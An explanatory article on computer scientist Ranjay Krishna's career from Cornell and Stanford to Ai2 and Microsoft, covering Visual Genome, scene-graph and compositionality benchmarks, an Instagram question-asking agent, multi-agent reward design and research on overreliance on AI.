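# Ranjay Krishna: Career and Main Works in Computer Vision and Multimodal AI

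## Education, teaching and posts, from Cornell to Microsoft

Ranjay Krishna is a computer scientist who works on computer vision, the study of how programs can extract information from images and video. He is on the faculty of the Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering at the University of Washington in Seattle. In March 2026, Microsoft hired him for its Superintelligence team. Before that, he directed PRIOR, the computer vision research team at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit. His best-known projects are Visual Genome, a dataset of densely annotated photographs, and Molmo, a family of open models that answer questions about images.

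Crowdsourcing means paying or inviting many people online to do small tasks, such as drawing a box around every dog in a photograph. Vision researchers rely on it for the labelled examples they use to train their programs. A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. For example, given a photograph of a kitchen and a question about what is on the stove, it writes a reply. It is one kind of multimodal model, which is a model that handles more than one type of data.

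A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them as open weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify. The weights alone do not reveal which data the model was trained on, and they are not enough to repeat the training. A fully open model therefore also comes with its training data, training code and evaluation tools. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, singles out Ai2 for releasing all of these when most leading AI laboratories do not. The difference between open weights and full openness is important to much of Krishna's later career, including the circumstances in which he left Ai2.

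### Cornell and Stanford

Krishna earned a bachelor's degree in electrical and computer engineering and computer science at Cornell University, then went to Stanford for a master's and a doctorate in computer science, according to a talk biography from the University of Washington's electrical engineering department (UW ECE, 2026). His 2016 master's thesis was about Visual Genome and, according to his homepage, won the Christofer Stephenson Memorial award for the best Stanford thesis in computer science.

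By then he had been publishing for a year. Of the three papers he lists for 2015, two are about describing images as graphs of objects and relationships. The third, written with several dozen co-authors, is about a crowdsourcing marketplace that its members would govern.

Krishna completed his doctorate in 2021. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists his dissertation as "Visual Intelligence Through Human Learning" and his advisers as Fei-Fei Li and Michael Bernstein. Li, a computer vision researcher, had led the creation of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train a generation of vision programs. Bernstein works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design systems around them, and much of his research concerns crowdsourcing. Krishna worked on computer vision problems, such as recognising how two objects in a picture relate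 to each other, and drew on human-computer interaction to treat the people who supply the labels as part of the system, with habits and error rates that a researcher can study and design for.

Besides signing Krishna's thesis, Li and Bernstein co-authored two papers he published in 2016. One, on detecting visual relationships, appeared at ECCV, a computer vision conference. The other, on faster crowdsourcing, appeared at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference.

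After his doctorate, Krishna spent a year as a research scientist at Facebook AI Research. The Allen School (2021) announced his appointment that November, while he was still there, as one of 15 new faculty from two hiring cycles, and expected him to start in September 2022. He taught his first courses at the University of Washington in 2023. The school said he aimed to build machines that acquire knowledge and skills through social interaction with people, so that someone with no programming experience could eventually adapt an AI system to their own needs. Of his earlier work, it described Visual Genome first and in the most detail, followed by a software agent that learned about images by asking social media users questions.

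### Teaching

Krishna taught at Stanford well before he finished his doctorate. He lists teaching CS131, "Computer Vision: Foundations and Applications", in 2017, 2018 and 2019, and he crowdsourced the class notes. In 2020 and 2021 he taught CS231n with Li and Danfei Xu.

CS231n is Stanford's course on deep learning for vision, and its notes and assignments are free online. Its full title in those years was "Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition". A convolutional network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across an image. Each filter produces a high value wherever the image matches the local pattern it has learned, such as an edge at a certain angle. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, combining edges into textures and textures into parts of objects. The network learns its filters from labelled examples, which is one reason datasets and the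 people who label them matter so much in the field.

At Washington he taught a deep learning course (CSE 493G1) every year from 2023 to 2025 and the computer vision course (CSE 455) in 2024 and 2025. In 2023 he also ran a seminar called "AI vs IA". "IA" usually stands for intelligence augmentation, the older programme of building computers that extend what people can do instead of doing it for them. The seminar is the only one of these courses that draws more on his training with Bernstein than with Li.

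### The RAIVN lab and PRIOR

Krishna co-directs the university's RAIVN (Reasoning, AI, and VisioN) lab. In early 2026 his own research group had two postdoctoral researchers and 13 doctoral students. He shared seven of the students with other advisers, including the roboticist Dieter Fox, the language researcher Yejin Choi and Linda Shapiro, who works with him on medical images. This sharing partly explains the range of his publications, which by then included work on robot manipulation, the diagnosis of tissue samples and the design of databases for video. Three earlier doctoral students had gone to Apple, Amazon and Ai2, and a former postdoctoral researcher, Wei-Chiu Ma, had become an assistant professor at Cornell.

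Krishna began at Ai2 as a research scientist, and an Ai2 staff page lists him in that position, with Ani Kembhavi as director of computer vision. The page must date from 2023 or 2024, because it also lists Ma, who was a postdoctoral researcher from 2023 to 2024. UW ECE introduced Krishna as director of PRIOR on 4 February 2026, so he took over sometime between the two dates.

He held both jobs at once, which was common in Seattle. Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive from July 2023, was also a professor at the Allen School, as was Hanna Hajishirzi, who helped lead the institute's work on language models. Ai2 gave Krishna engineers and enough computing power to train large models, and he led the development of Molmo there.

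### The move to Microsoft

On 12 March 2026 Ai2's board told the institute's staff of about 200 that Farhadi was stepping down. Bill Hilf, the board's chair, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale of AI, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. "The cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary," Hilf said, and the board had to ask whether keeping pace was the best use of philanthropic money. Later that month GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna, along with Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's former chief operating officer. The three researchers would keep their faculty posts. The news seemed sudden from outside, since Krishna had spoken on Ai2's behalf at an Nvidia conference only a week earlier.

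In a follow-up that spring, GeekWire named six more former Ai2 researchers now at Microsoft: Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. It put the total at ten or more. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures". That is a fair description of about one in twenty of its 200 staff, but a less fair one of the effect on model building, since the group included the core of the team behind OLMo, Ai2's open language model, and the person who had led Molmo.

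Peter Clark, the interim chief executive, thanked Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna and said that the institute had the people to carry on. Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded, as was a five-year, $152 million project to build open AI models for science, supported by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia. Noah Smith, who leads that project, stayed. In May, Clark described Ai2's direction as longer-term research, open models and applied AI, including work on "embodied AI" (AI for robots and other agents that act in physical surroundings).

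Ai2's funding beyond 2026 was less settled. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started the institute in 2014, and it was funded first by his company Vulcan and then by his estate. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on Allen's instructions. Unnamed sources told GeekWire that the foundation was replacing its overall annual grant to Ai2 with funding based on proposals from the institute, and that it was likely to favor real-world applications of AI over building open foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build applications). A spokesperson for the foundation responded that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that its wider strategy was still in development.

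It is unclear how far this explains Krishna's own decision. Hilf made the cost argument on the record, but he was talking about Farhadi. Only the unnamed sources linked the grant process to the departures. GeekWire quoted Farhadi on his reasons for joining Microsoft but did not quote Krishna. Still, Krishna's main project was a family of open foundation models, so he had an obvious interest in whether the institute's largest funder would keep paying for such models.

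### The Superintelligence team

Superintelligence usually means AI that would far exceed human ability across most intellectual work. Microsoft had little freedom to pursue it until late 2025. Its contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, barred it from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people in all areas) and capped the computing power it could use to train a model (Fortune, 2025). After the two companies renegotiated, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced the new team on 6 November 2025. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presented the move as an attempt to catch up in an expensive race.

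Suleyman (2025), in *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, called the goal "humanist superintelligence" and defined it as advanced AI that remains controllable and aligned and that amplifies human potential instead of replacing it. This definition states an aim but doesn't specify how the team would keep such a system under control. Commercially, Microsoft wants to depend less on OpenAI for its models, and the Ai2 group knew how to train good ones efficiently. A Microsoft spokesperson told GeekWire that the former Ai2 staff were working on the team's core mission and on post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a model responds after it has learned from a very large body of data.

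By late August 2026, Farhadi had taken over the team, according to the interview *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), in which he described self-sufficiency in AI as a long-term mission for the company. So Krishna again works in an organisation that Farhadi runs.

Microsoft has not made public which models, if any, Krishna has worked on. The company announced seven models on 2 June 2026, less than three months after hiring him. The keynote, Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), covers two models that generate and edit images, two for speech, one for transcription, one for reasoning in text and one for writing code. None of them is like Molmo, which takes a picture and answers questions about it, and the keynote does not mention Krishna. Microsoft offered to let developers tune the models' weights and promised a technical report, but did not mention publishing the training data or training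 code. By the definition given above, that falls short of a fully open release. The company announced seven more models on 18 November in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026).

In autumn 2026, when the Allen School reported his CAREER award, it still described Krishna as one of its professors and as co-director of RAIVN. His rank in February was assistant professor. The award is an NSF grant for early-career researchers, and his project aims to develop a new class of open-source video-language models that match or surpass proprietary ones.

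The proposal starts from a weakness. Current models recognise a basketball throw, Krishna said, but have trouble telling a layup from a jump shot. He wants to change three parts of the design:

- **How the model divides up a video.** A model processes video as tokens, small pieces of data, and existing systems cut every video up uniformly, whatever is happening in it. Krishna's tokens would follow the paths of objects through the scene. He and his students had published a version of this idea in 2025.
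- **What it can take in.** The encoder, the part that converts video into a form the model can use, would accept several videos at different resolutions instead of one fixed kind of input.
- **What it can produce.** Besides text, the output could be a trajectory or the outline of an object, so that a user could check which player the model was referring to.

Krishna won public funding to build open models at the university in the same year he joined a company building its own commercial models.

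### Honours

The CAREER award is the latest of Krishna's several honours. His homepage lists the prizes for his thesis and papers, and his UW ECE biography mentions the *MIT Technology Review* selection. In the table, UIST and CSCW are conferences on human-computer interaction, ACL is the main conference on computational linguistics, and CVPR is the main one on computer vision.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Work |
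|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Christofer Stephenson Memorial award | Stanford computer science | Master's thesis on Visual Genome |
| 2017 | Best paper honourable mention | UIST | Opening university research to large online crowds |
| 2020 | Best paper honourable mention | CSCW | How the metaphor used for an AI system changes people's view of it |
| 2021 | Outstanding paper | ACL | Why outliers spoil active learning, in which a model chooses the examples it wants labelled |
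| 2023 | Best paper honourable mention | CSCW | When explanations stop people from relying too much on AI |
| 2025 | Best paper honourable mention | CVPR | Molmo |
| 2025 | 35 under 35, Asia Pacific | *MIT Technology Review* | Personal recognition |
| 2026 | People to Watch | AIwire | Personal recognition |
| 2026 | CAREER award | National Science Foundation | Open video-language models |

Three of the five paper prizes come from human-computer interaction and only one from computer vision, the field he is better known for. Krishna shared the prizes with co-authors. He was not the first author of any of the four papers before Molmo, and he was the last author of the 2023 paper, a position that in computer science usually goes to the senior researcher who supervised the work.

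## Visual Genome and the description of images as graphs

A program can identify every object in a photograph without identifying how the objects relate to each other. Krishna gave an example in an interview for RSIP Vision's *ECCV 2016 Daily* (2016), a conference newsletter. In a picture of a person and a llama, the llama may be chasing the person or gently nudging them, and a machine must distinguish between the two to choose its next action. His early research focused on recording such relationships in a form that programs can use, and on collecting enough examples for them to learn from.

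### Scene graphs

A scene graph describes an image as objects, their attributes and the relationships between them. Take a photograph of a man riding a brown horse past a wooden fence. Its graph might contain:

- **Objects:** man, horse, fence
- **Attributes:** brown(horse), wooden(fence)
- **Relationships:** riding(man, horse), behind(fence, horse)

The order inside the brackets matters, since riding(horse, man) would mean that the horse is riding the man. The graph does not include the word "past" because a still image shows only that the fence is behind the horse. Each object also has a bounding box, a rectangle that marks where it appears and links the graph to the image.

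Johnson, Krishna and colleagues (2015), in *Image Retrieval using Scene Graphs*, used such graphs as search queries. For every image in a collection, their program tries out ways of assigning the objects in the query to boxes in the image. It scores an assignment by multiplying two kinds of probability:

score = ∏ P(object and its attributes | box) × ∏ P(positions of two boxes | relationship)

The first product covers the objects and the second covers the relationships. The second uses only the relative position and size of the boxes, so the score for "riding" depends on whether the man's box is placed and sized as usual relative to the horse's. Each image's place in the results depends on the highest score it can reach.

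The team collected graphs for 5,000 images and kept 1,000 of them for testing. In each of 150 trials, they searched with the full graph of one test image and recorded that image's rank in the results. The median rank was 28 with objects alone, 17.5 with attributes added, and 14 with relationships added as well. For short queries such as "sitting man on bench", the medians were 17, 12 and 11. Attributes therefore improved the median rank more than relationships did, but adding relationships raised the share of short queries that ranked a correct image first from 4.2% to 10.9%.

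In *Generating Semantically Precise Scene Graphs from Textual Descriptions for Improved Image Retrieval*, Schuster, Krishna and colleagues describe software they wrote to convert ordinary sentences into scene graphs, so that people can search for images without writing the graphs themselves. Searches with these automatic graphs put the right image in the top ten results 27.1% of the time, compared with 33.4% for graphs made by people.

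### How the team built Visual Genome

Visual Genome applied the same idea to 108,077 photographs. The project began as a tool to help reporters gather breaking-news pictures from the public and extract information from them, according to the Brown Institute's *Visual Genome* page, which names Krishna and Justin Johnson as the project team for 2014–2015. By the time of the preprint *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), the aim was a general dataset for training and testing models that reason about scenes. Krishna was the paper's contact and the first of its 12 authors, a position that in computer science usually goes to the person who did most of the work.

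The team experimented for 15 months before collecting the data in six. They found that workers who had to write relationships directly chose easy ones, such as wearing(man, shirt). Workers who described a picture in ordinary language started with its most striking part and then moved on to the rest. So the team collected descriptions first and built the graphs from them:

1. A worker draws three boxes on an image and writes a phrase about each region, such as "man jumping over a fire hydrant". Later workers see similar earlier phrases and have to add new ones, until the image has about 50. Software rejects near-copies, along with the 100 commonest phrases in the dataset, so that "sky is blue" does not take over.
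2. Another worker picks out the objects in each phrase and draws a tight box around each.
3. Workers add the attributes and relationships that the phrase mentions. This produces a small graph for the region.
4. The team combines the region graphs into one scene graph. Where two boxes almost coincide, workers confirm whether the "man" in one phrase is the "person" in another.
5. Workers write questions and answers about the whole image or one region. Every question begins with what, where, when, who, why or how.

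The team excluded yes/no questions because a program can do reasonably well on them by giving the same answer every time.

Three workers then voted on each annotation, and the team kept it if at least two judged it correct. For objects, the team used the faster checking method that Krishna and his colleagues had published in 2016. More than 33,000 people contributed through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and about 93% of them were in the United States. The team aimed to pay them $6–$8 an hour.

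People describing images freely use many words for the same thing. To connect these words, the team mapped them to WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and links specific meanings to broader ones, so that "man" and "boy" both lead to "person". The software started with the most common meaning of each word and applied hand-written corrections. For example, the most common meaning of "table" in WordNet is a set of data in rows and columns, but a table in a photograph is usually furniture. Krishna and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that the mapping was right for 86% of the nouns in descriptions and questions, 83.5% of attributes and 77.6% of relationships. WordNet has no entries for prepositions, so the mapping skipped "on", the most common relationship in the dataset.

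The journal version, *Visual Genome* (2017), has more annotations per image than the preprint. The totals below come from Stanford University's page for the dataset.

| Annotation | Total | Average per image |
|---|---|---|
| Region descriptions | 5.4 million | 50 |
| Objects | 3.8 million | 35 |
| Attributes | 2.8 million | 26 |
| Relationships | 2.3 million | 21 |
| Question-answer pairs | 1.7 million | 17 |

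### Learning relationships from few examples

Most relationships are rare, even in a large dataset. Many photographs show people, and many show fire hydrants, but few show a person jumping over a fire hydrant. A system that learns a separate detector for every combination of first object, predicate (the word or phrase linking two objects) and second object will have too few examples for most of them. With 100 kinds of object and 70 predicates, there are 100 × 70 × 100 = 700,000 combinations.

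In *Visual Relationship Detection with Language Priors* (2016), Lu, Krishna and colleagues trained one network to recognise 100 objects and another to recognise 70 predicates, such as "riding", from the image area covering both objects. To score "person riding horse", the program multiplies the confidence scores for "person", "riding" and "horse". It therefore needs 170 detectors instead of one for each of the 700,000 possible combinations. Lu and Krishna contributed equally to the paper.

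A second module uses only the words. It represents each object name as a list of 300 numbers, learned earlier from a large body of text, so that words with similar meanings have similar lists. Because "horse" and "elephant" have similar lists, the many examples of people riding horses raise the score of a person riding an elephant, even if no training image shows one. The researchers also trained this module to score frequent relationships above rare ones, which keeps the score of "dog driving car" low. The final score is the product of the visual score and the language score.

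They tested the system on a new set of 5,000 images with 6,672 types of relationship, of which 1,877 appeared only in the test images. They measured recall at 100, the share of labelled relationships that appear among the system's 100 most confident guesses (recall at 50 uses the top 50). They preferred recall to measures that penalise wrong guesses because nobody can label every relationship in a picture. Such measures would penalise the system for correctly finding that one person was taller than another if no worker had labelled that relationship.

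Random guessing would give a recall at 100 of about 0.014%. The visual module alone reached only 7.11% on predicates, even when given the correct objects and boxes. The full model did far better and beat the earlier systems. Much of its success therefore came from information about which relationships are likely between two kinds of object, whatever the picture shows.

In *Dense-Captioning Events in Videos* (2017), Krishna and his co-authors extended the idea of many descriptions per image to video. One sentence can rarely cover several minutes of footage, in which events follow one another or overlap. Their system finds the start and end of each event and writes a sentence about it, using the events before and after as context. They also released ActivityNet Captions, a dataset of videos with timed descriptions.

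### Guessing without looking

The preprint had presented the regularities in Visual Genome as useful knowledge. In the dataset's examples of riding, the riders are people, policemen and skateboarders, and the things they ride are horses, bikes and elephants. *Neural Motifs* (Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues, 2017) showed that a program could often use such regularities to predict the relationship between two related objects from their labels, without the image. The most frequent relationship for those labels in the dataset was correct 70% of the time, and the correct one was among the five most frequent 97% of the time.

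They turned this into a baseline, a simple method that any serious system should beat. It detects the objects in an image and outputs the most common relationship for each pair. For example, it might output "riding" for "man" and "horse", even if the man were feeding the horse. This baseline beat the best previous system by 1.4 points of recall on average, which suggested that published models with more elaborate image processing had learned less about relationships than their scores implied.

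The mix of labels made guessing easier. About 91% of the relationships that Zellers and colleagues analysed were geometric, such as "behind", or possessive, such as "has" and "wearing". Only 8.7% described activities such as carrying or eating, the kind in Krishna's llama example. Workers also worded the same relationship differently. In the earlier 5,000-image dataset, one might write "man kick ball" and another "person is kicking soccer ball", and software would count these as two types of relationship. According to *Large-Scale Visual Relationship Understanding* (2018), almost all the systems of the period used a small vocabulary or only the most frequent categories in Visual Genome. That made the task manageable but left out most of the variety the dataset was built to capture.

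Several fixes followed. The Visual Genome (2017) download page lists a version from July 2017 with files of aliases, which group different names for the same kind of object or relationship. Zellers and colleagues built the label statistics into a new model that also used the other objects in the scene, and gained another 2.9 points over their baseline. Other researchers changed the score by calculating recall separately for each type of relationship and averaging the results, so that good results on "on" could no longer mask poor results on "feeding". These changes reduced the benefit of the shortcut, but the data still contain the statistics that allow it.

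### Testing compositionality

By the early 2020s, many researchers had moved from predicting graphs to training vision-language models on images and captions from the web. The best known was OpenAI's CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image. Krishna's question about relationships became one about compositionality, the ability to understand a new combination from its parts. A model with this ability can tell "dog chases cat" from "cat chases dog", which use the same words.

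CREPE (2023), a benchmark from Krishna and his students, used scene graphs to test how well vision-language models handle combinations of objects, attributes and relations. The model must pick an image's true caption from a set that includes close but false alternatives. Some tests use combinations absent from the model's training data, and others use longer, more complex captions. Models did worse on unfamiliar combinations, and their accuracy fell as captions grew more complex, often to about chance. Larger training sets did not remove the problem.

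But researchers had produced the false captions with rules that swapped or inserted words, and the results were often ungrammatical or absurd. A program could reject "a horse riding a man" without seeing the picture. *SugarCrepe: Fixing Hackable Benchmarks for Vision-Language Compositionality* (2023) showed that text-only models could outscore leading vision-language models on existing benchmarks, including CREPE. Zellers and colleagues had found much the same weakness in relationship prediction, but this time Krishna's own group reported it.

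SugarCrepe used a language model to write fluent, plausible false captions, then filtered the test so that, as far as possible, text-only scores no longer favoured the true caption. On this test, several training methods that had seemed to improve compositionality helped much less than originally reported.

### Synthetic graphs and missing captions

Visual Genome's workers left out most of the relationships in each picture. The average image has 21 labelled relationships, though 35 objects can form over a thousand ordered pairs. *Synthetic Visual Genome* (2025), with Krishna as last author, used a "teacher" model to add some of the missing relationships to existing scene graphs and a filter to remove poor ones. The researchers trained a model called ROBIN on the result, had OpenAI's GPT-4o correct the graphs ROBIN produced for new images, and used the corrected graphs as further training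 data.

The three-billion-parameter version of ROBIN was trained on fewer than 3 million examples. On tests of relationship understanding, it outperformed models of similar size trained on more than 300 million examples, and some models with up to 13 billion parameters. This is good evidence that detailed relationship data is worth collecting, though ROBIN also benefited from the larger models that helped generate its training data.

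In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, with Krishna again as last author, attribute the lack of this detail in ordinary captions to reporting bias, people's habit of leaving out what seems obvious or irrelevant. Someone posting a photograph writes "at the game today!" rather than "37 people standing behind a field". The researchers searched training datasets for words about position, number, negation and time, then read samples to see how often the words described something visible. In LAION, a collection of about two billion web images and captions, they estimated that the words did so in 0.1% of captions for position, 1.7% for number, 0.1% for negation and 0.2% for time.

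Model scores followed a similar pattern. On tests where guessing gives 25%, versions of CLIP trained on LAION scored 26–31% for spatial reasoning but only 12–16% for negation, because they tended to ignore the word "not". Across 32 of these models, more data and computing power did not improve spatial or temporal reasoning and barely improved negation. Counting improved, but too slowly to reach human accuracy at any realistic scale.

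The title is a little stronger than the evidence. Increasing the size of LLaVA-1.5, a model that writes answers instead of scoring captions, from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters raised its spatial score from 37.6% to 61.7%. Some commercial models from 2024 scored above 97% on the spatial test, although the best result on negation was 64.7%. Their makers have not published the training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this came from scale and how much from better captions.

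The most practical result came from an experiment in which people captioned the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets were adapted from existing datasets, including PixMo, the later dataset used to train Molmo. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained each kind of information.

| Information in the caption | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | Instructions written for the study |
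|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

People writing captions mentioned little beyond what the instructions requested. Longer captions did not solve the problem, since they mostly added more of what people already tended to mention. Using a language model to write the captions did not reliably solve it either. In LLaVA-1.5's training data, much of it written by GPT-4, 12.4% of the text contained counting words, but only about 6% described a real count in the image. Some of GPT-4's spatial descriptions reversed left and right.

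Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect a full training set with their own instructions, so they instead trained LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 existing examples. Of these, 39% involved counting, to match the share their instructions had produced. The model's counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

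## Systems that learn from people and work with them

As a doctoral student, Krishna studied whether a program could collect labels by asking people about photographs they had posted online. Unlike Visual Genome's annotators, these people were not paid to answer, so the program also had to learn about their behaviour. Several of his later projects concern cooperation between software agents, between people and AI systems that are sometimes wrong, or between office workers and agents that could take over some of their tasks.

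### Asking questions that people will answer

Active learning usually selects the examples that a model is least certain about and assumes that someone will label them. Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, argue that this assumption fails on a social network because people can ignore dull or difficult questions. An easy question may get plenty of replies but is useless if the program can already answer it. The program therefore has to ask questions that are informative and that people are willing to answer.

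*Is This a Deer I See?* (2022), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), uses a photograph of a person beside an unfamiliar animal to show how a question's wording affects the reply. "What type of animal is that?" may get a sarcastic reply or none, while "Is that a dog I see?" is more likely to get a correction such as "No, that's a deer."

The team used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives a reward, a number that training teaches it to increase. Here the actions were questions, and the reward had two parts:

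reward = α × interaction reward + (1 − α) × knowledge reward

The knowledge reward is high when the vision model is uncertain about the answer. As the model trains on more labelled images of deer, its uncertainty falls, and so does the reward for asking about deer. The interaction reward comes from a classifier that estimates whether people will answer a new question. The team kept retraining this classifier on past questions, sorted by whether they had produced new information. The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances the two rewards. When α is zero, only the knowledge reward remains, which is ordinary active learning.

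An agent learning to write questions by trial and error would need far more attempts than people would tolerate. The researchers therefore first trained a network to represent realistic questions as points in a compact space and to turn those points back into words. During the experiment, the agent learned only which point to choose for each photograph.

The agent ran on Instagram for eight months and posted 236,000 questions as comments. It received about 70,000 responses, so most of the 236,000 users mentioned in Krishna and colleagues' abstract never replied. The share of questions that drew an informative answer rose from 22% to 33%. When human editors reworded the agent's questions without changing their purpose, the share was 37%.

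The team measured learning by testing the vision model on 50,104 social media images with questions and answers from paid annotators. Its accuracy rose from 18.13% to 39.44%. The abstract reports this as a 112% improvement, though the relative increase calculated from these figures is about 118%.

Three other agents showed why the reward needed both parts:

- **Knowledge reward only (active learning).** This agent asked long, difficult questions, such as whether some tools were for left-handed or right-handed people. Its response rate fell to 12.3%. It posted 274,893 questions, received 30,000 responses and levelled off at 31.4% accuracy. The full agent's score was eight percentage points higher, a relative advantage of 25.6%.
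- **Interaction reward only.** This agent had the highest response rate, but it kept asking about colours and the time of day, and the vision model did not improve.
- **Both rewards, with free choice of words.** This agent produced incoherent questions, and the team stopped it when its response rate reached 6%.

The same number of labels from existing datasets, including Visual Genome, raised accuracy from 11.24% to only 17.45%. But the test images came from social media, like the agent's own data, so the comparison shows that the agent adapted to its surroundings and gives little evidence of whether its labels would be better elsewhere.

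Over time the agent asked more about materials, colours and whether an object was present, and less about counts, actions and reasons. This shift suited the people answering but could leave gaps in the data. For instance, Krishna's 2026 research on captions found that information about counts, among other things, was scarce.

Stanford's ethics board approved the experiment. Each question began "We are a computer science research project", and the account's profile carried the same message. The researchers did not ask users' permission beforehand. After 48 hours they sent each person a direct message, whether or not the person had replied, explaining that answers would help an AI agent recognise concepts in images. People could then ask the team not to use their response.

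The introduction did not mention AI. The team tested whether identifying the agent as an AI affected the response rate and found no statistically significant difference, which suggests that fuller disclosure would have had little effect on responses. Earlier social media experiments, including one at Facebook, drew public criticism because users did not know about them. Krishna's team was more open, but it asked for consent after the event, so part of the same objection still applies.

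Crowd workers checked every question for offensive content before the agent posted it. The agent could also learn from harmful replies, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did when it began posting antisocial messages learned from Twitter users. Stanford HAI notes that Krishna's agent chose whom to contact, so users could not organise an attack on it in the same way. It could still learn prejudice from sincere answers, and Krishna said that such biases needed much more research.

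### Rewarding agents for being predictable

The Instagram agent had to anticipate how people would react to it. *ELIGN* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied a related idea to teams of software agents. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, with Krishna as last author. In its full title, "Expectation Alignment as a Multi-Agent Intrinsic Reward", "alignment" means being predictable to other agents, not agreement with human values, as it usually does in AI safety.

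An extrinsic reward, such as points for reaching a goal, comes from the task and may arrive too rarely to guide learning. Researchers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which an agent calculates from its own experience whether or not it has made progress on the task. A common kind is a curiosity reward, which encourages an agent to seek situations it predicts badly.

Curiosity can help agents find goals, but it does not help them share the goals out. Suppose three agents have to occupy three places and each sees only its immediate surroundings. They may all head for the same place. Ma and colleagues took their solution from zoology, where researchers explain the coordinated movement of animals such as locusts by each animal's responses to its near neighbours. Their method gives agent *i* a higher reward when its neighbours can predict what happens next:

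r_in = −(1/|N|) × Σ_j ‖o′ − f(o, a)‖

*N* is the set of agents that *i* can see, including itself, and |*N*| is their number. For each neighbour *j*, *o* is the part of the scene visible to both agents, *a* is the action *i* takes, *f*(*o*, *a*) is the predicted next observation, and *o*′ is the actual one. The double bars measure the distance between the two. Ideally *f* would be the neighbour's own prediction model. Agents that train separately have no access to each other's models, so *i* substitutes its own. It then adds the result to the task reward:

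total reward = task reward + β × r_in

The weight β is one divided by the number of values in an observation.

In an example with two agents, a goal is just above agent *i*, and agent *j* expects *i* to move up and take it. If *i* moves up and the prediction error is 0.1 from its own point of view and 0.3 from *j*'s, the intrinsic reward is −(0.1 + 0.3)/2 = −0.2. If *i* moves down instead and the errors are 0.9 and 1.1, the reward is −1.0. An observation that records a two-dimensional position and velocity for each agent has eight values, so β is 1/8 and the two moves add −0.025 and −0.125 to the total reward. If neither move earns a task reward yet, *i* does better by moving up. Agent *j* can then leave that goal to *i* and look for another.

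These numbers are illustrative. The penalty depends on how badly the prediction model predicts the result. The model receives *i*'s action as an input, so moving down is not surprising in itself.

Against adversaries, the researchers removed the minus sign to reward an agent for being hard to predict. They tested the method in five tasks in a simple two-dimensional world and one in a football simulator. The table compares the best version of ELIGN with the best of three alternatives: the task reward alone and two forms of curiosity. Scores are average rewards over five training runs, with standard errors, and higher is better.

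| Task | Type | Best alternative | Best ELIGN version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupy several goals | Cooperative | 139.07 ± 13.63 | 155.88 ± 5.11 |
| The same, with agents of different sizes and speeds | Cooperative | 286.22 ± 9.97 | 311.67 ± 10.88 |
| Hide the true goal from an adversary | Competitive | 93.60 ± 8.61 | 101.72 ± 6.31 |
| Escape pursuers | Competitive | −3.57 ± 1.75 | −2.51 ± 1.70 |
| Keep adversaries away from a goal | Competitive | 11.88 ± 2.88 | 19.46 ± 5.05 |
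| Score in simulated football | Competitive | 0.024 ± 0.004 | 0.025 ± 0.001 |

ELIGN had the highest average in all six tasks, but every gap is less than twice its combined standard error, so the evidence for any single task is modest. The football result is practically a tie. A version based on predictability to oneself or to teammates worked best in the cooperative tasks, while one based on unpredictability to adversaries worked best in three of the four competitive tasks.

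Other tests support the proposed explanation. When agents started at equal distances from all the goals, those trained with ELIGN tended to divide the goals among themselves, while those trained without it moved towards the same one. Adding noise to the prediction model made performance worse. The method also did less well when Ma and colleagues increased the number of agents with different sizes and speeds from four to six. With six, curiosity scored 702.73 and the best version of ELIGN scored 646.70. An agent's own model is probably a poorer substitute for its neighbour's when the two agents have different abilities.

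The test environments had few possible actions and needed little exploration, which may have put curiosity at a disadvantage. The researchers also warned that predictable behaviour is not necessarily interpretable.

### When people check an AI's answer

People who work with AI systems often accept wrong answers. Researchers call this overreliance and measure it as the share of an AI's incorrect answers that people accept. In earlier experiments, explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse, even though a bad explanation should reveal a bad answer. Some researchers concluded that explanations increase trust regardless of their quality, or that people fix on the AI's answer once they have seen it.

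*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh effort against benefits, often without being aware of it, when they choose whether to do a task themselves, check an AI's answer or accept it unchecked. Accepting the answer takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. Checking becomes more attractive when a mistake would have worse consequences, or when an explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. Krishna was the last author of the paper, which the team presented at CSCW in 2023.

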